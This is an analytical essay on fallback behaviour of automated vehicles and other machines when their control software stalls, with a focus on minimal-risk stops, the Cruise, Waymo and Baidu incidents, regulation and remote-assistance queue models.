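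Experiments suggest that 10 s is enough for many drivers but not all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 s, with a median of roughly 4.5 s when they had been watching the road and 6 s when they had been reading. Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 s of warning before an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner but generally drove worse. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people took longer to take over when they had been holding a device such as a phone.

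These times rule out the driver as the immediate response to a stall. The car approaching the crate has 0.83 s to react, and the operator in Tempe looked up only about a second before the impact. Until the person is ready, something other than the stalled network has to drive. The stored trajectories in Pek and colleagues' examples cover only 4 or 5 s, so a car that relied on them could be stationary before its driver had taken the wheel. Regulation 157 accordingly lets the minimal-risk manoeuvre start at once after a severe failure. To give the driver the full 10 s, the car needs a second controller that can keep it in its lane and at a safe distance from other vehicles for at least that long.

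## Choosing a safe state to end in

A fallback controller that takes over from a stalled network has to bring the car to a stop, because a stored trajectory lasts only a few seconds and even a backup that can keep to its lane shouldn't drive for hours. Where the car stops determines how capable the fallback has to be. A car that must reach a parking space needs much more working equipment than one that only has to brake.

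SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the levels of driving automation in a document called J3016. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues quote its definition of a minimal-risk condition in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*. This is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal-risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them, whereas a level 4 system must reach the minimal-risk condition by itself.

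A "minimal-risk condition" is minimal only in comparison with the other options available at the time. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a car in this condition is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It may still end in a minimal-risk condition, as any other manoeuvre may.

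### Does a stop in the lane count?

J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure, so a badly damaged system can meet the definition by doing very little. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the automated system can reach in its current state. The expected condition is what a working system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road.

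If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the best attainable result and the expected one are both a stop in the lane, because no driver could get the car to the shoulder. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best attainable result, but the expected one is still the shoulder, so the system has failed even if it chose the best option left.

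A stalled network is like the deer strike in that the engine, brakes and road are all fine. By this test, a car that stops in its lane because its computer froze falls short of what people should expect of a level 4 car.

The main argument for the split is that the definition is circular without it. If the minimal-risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system that can stop reaches it, and a car that can only stop in its lane qualifies as level 4. One practical difficulty, acknowledged in the post, is that engineers would have to decide where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

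### Four places to end a trip

| Where the trip ends | What must still work | Risk to passengers | Risk to following traffic | Effect on emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Brakes, and steering on a bend | A collision from behind | Drivers must brake or swerve | Can block the road |
| On the shoulder | Steering, some engine power, and sensors facing sideways and backwards | Passing traffic, especially for anyone who gets out | Lane changes by a faulty car | Can block a shoulder that ambulances use |
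| Off the road, at an exit or car park | Nearly everything, for several minutes | Another fault on the way | A slow car ahead | Usually little |
| At the destination, in a reduced mode | Nearly everything, for the rest of the trip | Another fault, over a longer time | A slow car ahead, for longer | Usually little |

Stopping on the shoulder takes much longer than stopping in the lane. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in its lane within 7.5 s and 113 m. If it starts in the middle lane of three and needs 5 s for each of two lane changes before it brakes, it stops on the shoulder after 17.5 s and 413 m. A stored trajectory lasts far less than 17.5 s, so a shoulder stop needs a fallback that can perceive other traffic and plan around it.

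The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, recommends parking outside the traffic lanes but lists cases where stopping in the lane is the best or only option, such as a broken axle, a flooded road, or redundant sensors that contradict each other. Stop-and-go traffic can also keep a car from reaching the roadside before its reserve battery runs out. The paper therefore recommends that designers preserve the car's ability to make a controlled stop at every moment, including while it is heading for a better place to stop. Once stationary, the car should stay in place even if it loses all power.

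García and colleagues note that a shoulder may be too narrow or hemmed in by barriers, and that passing traffic remains a danger. They cite a ranking of stopping places from lowest to highest risk: designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and stops that block the traffic lane completely. They propose building more of the safer stopping places, such as "safe harbours" on unused land at motorway junctions and refuge lanes beyond the hard shoulder. A car with a fault would enter a refuge lane at no more than 30 km/h. These places help only if the car can still drive well enough to reach one.

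Finishing the trip makes sense when a car has lost a backup but all its functions still work. If one of two power supplies fails, for example, the car still drives normally but has no backup for the next failure. If the remaining supply fails once in 10,000 hours on average, a ten-minute drive to a depot carries a 1-in-60,000 chance of losing all power while moving. Kröger and Brettin found that neither the European rules nor the main standards specify how to handle such partial failures.

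### A city street and an elevated motorway

Engineers can compare these options by adding the risk of the manoeuvre to the risk of standing still afterwards. The British standards body BSI recommends considering both together in its guidance, BSI Flex 1888. For a car that stops in its lane, the chance that somebody suffers a serious injury is roughly

q · h · T

where q is the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the stationary car, h is the chance that such a collision causes a serious injury, and T is the waiting time in minutes. For a car that moves somewhere safer first, it is roughly the chance of a crash on the way times the chance that this crash causes a serious injury, provided the place it reaches is almost free of risk.

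The following figures are hypothetical. The motorway is elevated and has no shoulder, so the alternative to stopping in the lane is to drive slowly to the next exit. On the city street, the alternative is to pull over to the kerb while relying on damaged sensors.

| | City street | Elevated motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per minute that a vehicle hits the stopped car | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
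| Chance that this causes a serious injury | 2% | 30% |
| **Stop in lane for 20 minutes: serious injuries per million stops** | **4** | **600** |
| Chance of a crash while moving somewhere safer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that this causes a serious injury | 20% | 30% |
| **Move somewhere safer: serious injuries per million attempts** | **20** | **60** |

With these figures, the car should stop at once in the city and keep driving on the motorway. Stopping in the lane becomes the worse choice if help takes more than 2 minutes to arrive on the motorway, or more than 100 minutes in the city. Stopping is more dangerous on the motorway because other drivers approach faster, need more distance to stop, and hit harder. Passengers on an elevated road also have nowhere to walk to.

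FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), a definition from an EU project, gives two examples that follow the same pattern. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar stops immediately.

The city result can easily change, however, because the calculation leaves out people waiting for an ambulance. If one stop in 1,000 delays an ambulance and one such delay in 50 causes serious harm, that adds 20 cases per million stops. Stopping in the lane then causes 24, slightly more than pulling over, although an engineer who counted only collisions would still choose to stop in the lane.

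### When pulling over did the harm: San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath before stopping again, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

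Cruise explained the movement in its recall report to NHTSA. After a collision, its software chose a response based on the type of impact, and in many cases it pulled the car out of traffic to avoid causing further crashes. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in 2024 that the pedestrian's lower legs had remained visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software failed to track where she was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

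The computer hadn't stalled, but the crash shows a weakness in any rule that a disabled car should clear the road. Pulling over after a minor bump may well reduce the average risk, but this car had no reliable evidence that the space under and around it was empty. With a person under it, moving was almost certain to cause injury. A car whose main network has stalled may have even less evidence, because its fallback often uses fewer sensors.

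*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes the crash in a survey of harmful stops and attributes the additional harm to a sudden stop. The recall report doesn't support that reading, since it attributes the dragging to the movement after the stop.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 to 100 million miles. The drawback is that more cars will block a lane after a crash in which nobody is hurt.

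Under European law, as Kröger and Brettin explain, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal-risk condition and start moving again only once its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. But these rules protect someone under the car only if the software treats the first stop as the end of the manoeuvre. Cruise's software went on to pull over, so a rule about leaving the minimal-risk condition might not have applied.

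The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, examined what the company had told officials and reported in 2024 that Cruise's staff had played the full video in meetings without pointing out the dragging. Poor internet connections had sometimes interfered with the playback. Investigators need the car's complete record up to its final stop, because a clip ending at the first halt would have left out the dragging, which was the car's worst error.

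### Machines that can't simply stop

A car can at least stand still without using energy, but stopping some other machines causes an accident. Their fallback has to keep working until the machine reaches a state where it can stop safely.

**Aircraft.** An aeroplane whose controller stops sending commands has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Garmin's Autoland, a system for some light aircraft, takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Reaching that safe state may take half an hour, so this fallback needs nearly all of a pilot's abilities. Large airliners instead use redundant computers and switch to simpler control laws when components fail, which keeps the aircraft flyable for the crew.

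**Drones.** A drone's onboard flight controller keeps working when the radio link is lost, so the drone can carry out a stored instruction. Many drones climb to a preset height, fly back to where they took off and land. Others hover or land on the spot, and fixed-wing drones, which can't hover, circle. Each choice has risks. A drone flying home may hit a tower taller than the preset height, and one landing on the spot may come down on a crowd or in a lake.

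Waiting also uses up the battery. A drone that is 3 km from home, with a ground speed of 10 m/s against the wind, needs five minutes to return. An operator who wants it to hover for two minutes in case the link recovers must keep at least seven minutes of power in reserve, plus enough to land.

**Balancing robots.** An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes stops that cut the power immediately from stops that bring the machine to rest first. Cutting the power immediately is a good emergency stop for a conveyor belt, but it makes a standing humanoid robot collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A better fallback is for the robot to crouch or sit down before its power is cut. This takes a second or more, so a balance controller has to keep running on a computer that doesn't depend on the stalled model. If that controller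 also fails, the remaining protection is to have kept people far enough away. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 m as it falls.

**Automated insulin delivery.** These systems measure a diabetic person's glucose every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump. If the software stalls, stopping the insulin can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood within hours, but continuing a high dose can lower glucose until the person loses consciousness. The pump therefore usually falls back to a fixed background rate that the user has set in advance with a doctor.

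OpenAPS, an open-source design, gives its commands an expiry time. Its software sets a temporary rate, typically for 30 minutes, and keeps renewing it. If the software stops sending commands, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to the background rate, so no watchdog has to detect the stall. Suppose the background rate is 1 unit an hour and the last command was 4. With a 30-minute limit, the person receives at most 1.5 units too many. If the pump held that command through eight hours of sleep, the excess would be 24 units.

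### What the new rules require

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which differ in legal effect:

- **The global technical regulation** is not directly binding on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and must give a reason if it can't.
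- **Regulation 185** sets conditions for approving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

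Both use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim than "minimal". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes one of the last changes to the global text. The drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and set the deceleration there at 4 m/s². This is gentler than the 6 m/s² in the crate example and gives drivers behind more time to respond. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, also normally limits deceleration in a minimal-risk manoeuvre to 4 m/s².

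The rules set when a car must reach the condition, but not where. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The document lists the lane, the shoulder, a place beyond the next highway exit and the nearest parking spot as possible end states. GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE proposed guidance requiring every type of automated driving feature to at least aim for a safe and lawful stopping place after leaving the conditions it was designed for. The guidance document is still a draft, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

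Manufacturers will have to report cases in which a system needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. But in an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the text doesn't require such a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define, or when conflicts occur along the way. On this reading, a car that stops across a fire station's exit without hitting anything has reached the condition, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to report a failure. Crashes have separate reporting thresholds.

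A separate requirement forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under British draft guidance from April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car may still make others adjust their speed in normal driving, such as when it joins from a slip road or waits to turn. These examples don't cover how long a broken-down car may block a lane. In September, Britain submitted another paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on open questions about the condition, including its definition, how to assess its risk and what must happen afterwards.

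China's standard GB 44721-2026 is more specific about where a vehicle should stop. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told the news agency Xinhua that it aims for a level 3 vehicle to stop at the roadside and a level 4 vehicle in a safe area, in both cases without obstructing traffic (Tang, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). The standard is mandatory for level 3 and level 4 cars, buses and lorries, but excludes automated parking systems. It was approved on 30 July 2026 and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to the industry ministry's statement in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布*.

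As Sun describes them, the Chinese goals resemble the Stanford post's "expected" condition in that they don't depend on what a particular system can do. But the Chinese standard requires less of level 3 than of level 4, whereas the post's expected condition is the same at every level, and the level determines only whether the driver or the system must reach it. A level 4 car that can only brake in its lane would not meet the Chinese goal for that level, although the UN's draft guidance lists the same stop as a possible end state.

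### Is blocking a road a safety failure?

One view is that a car that stops in the road without hitting anyone has failed only as a service. J3016 supports this, since it defines the minimal-risk condition by the risk of a crash. People who hold this view can also point out that human drivers' cars break down in traffic every day. They can argue that punishing stops would encourage developers to keep cars moving when the software is unsure, and the Cruise crash is a good example of the harm that can result.

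The opposing view is that delay can injure people too. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless car that stopped near a shooting in Austin, Texas, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. The car blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way. Tandon and colleagues also cite complaints from San Francisco's transport agency about cars that blocked fire stations, buses and trams. FAME's definition could cover such harm because it refers to reducing the risk of a collision "or other loss".

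These incidents show that blocking can interfere with emergency work, but not how often it injures anybody. Tandon and colleagues collected public reports, which don't include the number of uneventful stops or what would have happened to each patient without the delay. Crash databases don't show that blocking is harmless either, because they don't record people who died waiting for an ambulance.

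The safety view seems right for any stop that foreseeably exposes people to injury, whether from a collision or a late ambulance. That includes nearly every stop in a motorway lane and some on city streets, but hardly any on an empty side road at night. A stop can be a safety failure even when it was the best option left, a point the Stanford post makes about the deer strike. To measure the harm from blocking, operators would have to log the place and duration of every stop in a traffic lane and any emergency vehicle it delayed, even when nothing hit the car.

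## When a whole fleet waits for remote help or a network

A driverless car that stops in a lane may delay one ambulance. If a hundred cars stop within minutes, they can block many streets, and the operator may not have enough people to move them. Robotaxi fleets are prone to common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several units at once, because their cars run the same software and depend on the same staff, data centres and mobile networks.

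Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each car's computer fails independently once in 10,000 hours. On average, a car somewhere in the fleet stops every ten hours, and a tow truck can deal with it. If the cars instead rely on a shared cloud service that fails at the same rate, each car stops just as often, but all 1,000 stop together. The failure rate per car therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases.

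### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had 829 robotaxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer.

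The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's blog post, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But in the evening, the cars sent requests faster than the assistants could answer them. The company's filing and the city's records give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
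| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold at 5:53 pm |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
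| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is about two stops per car, not more than 1,500 stalled cars, as some accounts reported. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The count omits shorter stops and doesn't give the length of the longer ones, so nobody can use it to calculate how long the cars blocked the streets.

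The city's transport agency found reports of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A similar failure occurred in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response until the mayor texted the company.

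San Francisco acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout. The ambulance delay is more specific evidence because the city identified the car as the obstacle, but the city doesn't report what happened to the patient. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car, while the city documented at least four incidents.

### What Waymo changed and what critics want

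Waymo told the CPUC that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had improved staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people it had added. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43.

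Waymo does not think the blackout raised safety or reliability issues that call for new rules. San Francisco disagrees and wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, exercises with city agencies to test those plans, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how Waymo at first treated its stoppage figures as confidential. The company released the totals three weeks later, but the more detailed records remained confidential.

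CPUC staff later asked Waymo for its procedures to keep riders safe during disruptions, and the company supplied them in May, according to a letter from the CPUC (2026). From July 2026, a state law also required operators to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

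Koopman's distinction helps find the cause, but it shouldn't limit the remedy. If a car can't leave a junction until a person answers, the time that person takes is part of the car's latency. Waymo could have shortened the wait with more staff or with software that requested help less often.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause is poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can create longer delays than a staff shortage would by itself. Smith also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front is 200th in the queue for help, the cars behind it can't move even if they are answered first.

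### How a queue of waiting cars grows

A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a queue can grow. Suppose 500 cars are driving through a blackout, and each asks for help again two minutes after its last request was answered. Forty assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer at most 80 requests a minute.

Each car goes through a cycle of driving, asking and waiting. With 500 cars sharing 80 answers a minute, the average cycle takes at least 500/80 = 6.25 minutes. The car drives for two of those minutes, so it waits for at least 4.25, including the 30 seconds in which an assistant deals with its request. In general,

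mean wait ≥ N·s/c − Z

where N is the number of cars, s is the time per answer, c is the number of assistants and Z is the driving time between an answer and the next request. The wait also can't be shorter than s.

Engineers call this a closed queue, because the number of cars is fixed and a waiting car sends no further requests. The queue therefore stops growing at some point, but by then most of the fleet may be standing still. These are the best possible averages, and requests that happen to arrive together would make them worse:

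| Cars in the blackout | Mean wait | Cars standing | Cars driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 min | 40 | 160 |
| 300 | 1.75 min | 140 | 160 |
| 500 | 4.25 min | 340 | 160 |
| 800 | 8 min | 640 | 160 |

The assistants can keep at most 160 cars moving. Above 200 cars, each additional car means one more stopped in the road. A fleet can therefore cope for hours and then jam soon after demand passes the limit, which fits what happened in San Francisco. Waymo has not published enough data to confirm this explanation. Nightfall at about 5 pm may also have made the junctions harder to judge.

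The model also allows a comparison of remedies for the 500 cars:

| Change | Mean wait | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 min | 340 |
| 80 assistants instead of 40 | 1.1 min | 180 |
| Cars ask after 4 minutes of driving | 2.25 min | 180 |
| Cars ask after 6 minutes of driving | 0.5 min | 38 |
| Each answer takes 45 seconds | 7.4 min | 393 |

Halving the rate at which moving cars request help frees as many cars as doubling the staff, and an operator can make that change in software during the emergency. The last row shows how a jam can make itself worse. If stopped cars make junctions more confusing, assistants take longer to answer each request, which delays all the other cars too.

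Suspending the service doesn't immediately shorten the queue, because cars on their way to a depot still have to cross dark junctions. This may be one reason the city's reports peaked after 5:55 pm. Waymo says it told cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves, which is better than recalling them all at once.

### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service stopped on roads across Wuhan in central China. The evidence for the details varies:

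| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Many cars stopped in the middle of roads and could not move | Police statement |
| The cause was a suspected "system failure", and nobody was injured | Police statement |
| At least 100 cars stopped | A traffic police officer, in a video |
| Some riders were stuck for nearly two hours | Local media, including a rider's account |
| Other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars from behind | Online videos and press reports |
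| The cars lost their link to the cloud, which triggered an automatic stop | A press report that names no source |

The police received the first calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The officer's figure comes from Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer also said that the doors opened but that some riders were afraid to get out into heavy traffic.

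*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one rider who was on an elevated section of a ring road and whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and after half an hour an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's central system was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software.

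In July, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) stated as fact, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, that the connection had failed and that the cars had responded with a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping where they were. This is plausible, since a failed connection would explain why so many cars stopped together. Another rider, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), also heard from customer service that the network had failed. But the message and the agent may both have given a standard explanation, and the police had named only a system failure.

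The same rider reached customer service through the car's emergency button within seconds, so mobile communication hadn't failed everywhere. If a link did fail, it may have been inside Baidu's own systems. The car on the ring road eventually pulled off the main carriageway once its emergency system responded, so at least that car could apparently still drive and had been stopped in traffic because it lacked permission or instructions.

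A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities, according to Gioino (2026) in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was granting permission again.

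Baidu's service in Wuhan, which had closed on 1 April, partly reopened in outer districts in August. That month, the company updated its terms of service to list network failures, lost communications and power cuts as known risks that riders accept when they order a car. These terms do nothing for drivers who run into a stopped robotaxi. FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage or what it had fixed. Without that information, other operators can't learn from the fault.

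### China's rule for lost links

Ifeng reported that the draft of the Chinese standard GB 44721-2026 that went forward for approval in June 2026 has a rule that would apply to this kind of failure. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond reasonably using its own systems and can't leave the problem to remote staff. Internet Info Agency (2026) similarly wrote that the draft required level 4 systems to manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself.

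TechNode reports that the final version covers remote assistance, but it doesn't describe a clause on lost links. The drafter's account of the final standard in Tang doesn't describe one either, though it states that a level 4 system drives independently within its design conditions. These accounts are consistent with the reported rule but don't confirm that its wording survived, so an engineer should check the clause in the final standard before designing to it.

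The reported wording also doesn't define when remote assistance has failed. Waymo's cars in San Francisco could still reach the assistants, who were working but slow. If a car may wait as long as an answer could still come, the rule requires only that the car eventually move. No recording could prove a violation, because the car might still move after the recording ends. An inspector could test a bounded-response requirement, such as "If no answer comes within 20 seconds, the car continues or parks using its own systems."

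Under the June draft, models approved before the standard takes effect in July 2027 would have until August 2028 to comply.

Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required operators of driverless test cars to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Operators also need one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval. The 15-minute rule is reasonable for a single breakdown but hard to meet in a mass stoppage. If a crew takes ten minutes to reach each car, it cannot get to a second one in time, so 100 stopped cars would require 100 crews on duty.

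### When waiting cars run out of charge

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

The report doesn't show that the cars were waiting for remote help. Human drivers were stuck too, one of them for two hours. But the event raises a problem that the queue model leaves out, which is that an electric car uses energy even when it stands still. If its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 2.5 kW, for example, a car with 5 kWh left can wait for two hours. After that, it can't drive even if a remote assistant answers.

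A long stall can drain the battery of a car that only needs permission to move. The car then needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping cars with little charge away from large events. During a stoppage, remote assistants should help cars with low batteries while those cars still have enough charge to reach a safe parking place.

### Computing in the car or in the cloud

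Some engineers propose using a data centre to run the neural network that drives the car, so the car would need a connection even to recognise an obstacle. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, argue that this can be safer than computing in the car, because a powerful remote computer may save more time than the connection adds.

They tested emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. A car, a truck and a motorbike drove towards a stationary obstacle at 20, 40 and 60 mph, with a camera taking ten pictures a second. For each computer, they chose the most accurate detector that could respond within 100 ms:

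| | In the vehicle | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Low-power Jetson AGX Orin | Server with an RTX A5000 GPU |
| Size of detector | Medium | Extra-large |
| Detection accuracy score | 51.5 | 54.7 |
| Inference time | 95 ms | 29 ms |
| Median network round trip | – | 22 ms |
| Total | 95 ms | 51 ms |

With the median network delay, the cloud version detected obstacles almost 20 m earlier than the on-board version. At 40 and 60 mph, vehicles using the on-board version often stopped in or near the zone that Sharma and colleagues marked as unsafe.

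Little of this advantage comes from faster computing. At 60 mph, a vehicle travels only 1.2 m in the 44 ms that the cloud saved. Most of the 20 m must come from the larger detector, which recognised the obstacle from further away. The on-board computer could run that detector too, but it took 126 ms, which exceeded the 100 ms limit. At 60 mph, the vehicle would have travelled another 0.8 m in the additional 31 ms. A vehicle that ran the larger detector despite this delay, and skipped the pictures it had no time to process, might have gained most of the benefit without a network.

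Sharma and colleagues also give a condition for the cloud to respond faster. The network delay must be less than

T_v/(1 − F·T_v) − T_c/(1 − F·T_c)

where T_v and T_c are the inference times in the vehicle and the cloud, and F is the number of pictures per second. With their figures, the cloud would win at any network delay below 1.86 s. That is far too generous. The formula comes from a queueing model in which pictures arrive at random intervals and processing times vary widely. But the camera takes a picture every 100 ms and the vehicle's computer normally needs 95 ms for each, so there is hardly any queue. Without queues, the limit is 95 − 29 = 66 ms.

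With a network delay of 55 to 65 ms, a truck using the cloud version at 60 mph braked too late. When the delay exceeded the 99th percentile, trucks were unsafe even at 40 mph. Sharma and colleagues call such delays rare, but at ten pictures a second, a delay that affects one picture in a hundred occurs every ten seconds on average.

Sharma and colleagues simulated the vehicle-to-cloud connection by adding typical and high delays from separate network measurements, so the connection could be slow but never drop out. They also used a single camera, small images of about 20 kB and a stationary obstacle. No run included an outage that cut off many vehicles at once.

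The study is reasonable evidence that a remote computer can help a car with a good connection. It didn't test what happens when the connection fails, so it doesn't support removing the on-board system. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the two. In a safe combination, the remote computer could improve the car's perception, but the car would always drive slowly enough that it could brake in time relying on its own detector alone.

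### Designing a fleet that can lose its help

The most effective change is to let each car decide for itself whether to proceed when no answer comes. At a dark junction, a car could ask for confirmation but go ahead after a time limit if its own sensors show the way is clear. If they don't, it should park before the junction instead of waiting in the lane. It needs to make this decision while it still has somewhere to pull over.

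However, confirmation may prevent some crashes. Waymo introduced its checks out of caution, and the 7,000 crossings don't show that the checks are unnecessary. Remote assistants had confirmed some of those crossings, and even if none led to a serious crash, the true rate of serious crashes could be as high as about 1 in 2,300 crossings at 95% confidence. An operator should therefore let cars decide for themselves first at simple junctions with good visibility, and compare their decisions with the assistants' answers before removing the check.

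Cars can also share answers. Suppose the 500 cars in the model are driving among 100 dark junctions. If an assistant confirms that a signal is dead and every car can use that answer for five minutes, the assistants need to give only 20 answers a minute, well below their limit of 80. Waymo's marking of a blackout region works in a similar way. But cars can't share an answer about whether a junction is clear, because the traffic changes within seconds.

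Operators also need to stagger requests. If a lost connection returns and 500 cars ask for help in the same second, the last one waits more than six minutes. If each car sends its request at a random moment in the next ten minutes, the assistants receive about 50 requests a minute and can keep up. Only parked cars should delay their requests this way. A car blocking an ambulance or holding up several others needs an answer immediately. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo has since introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

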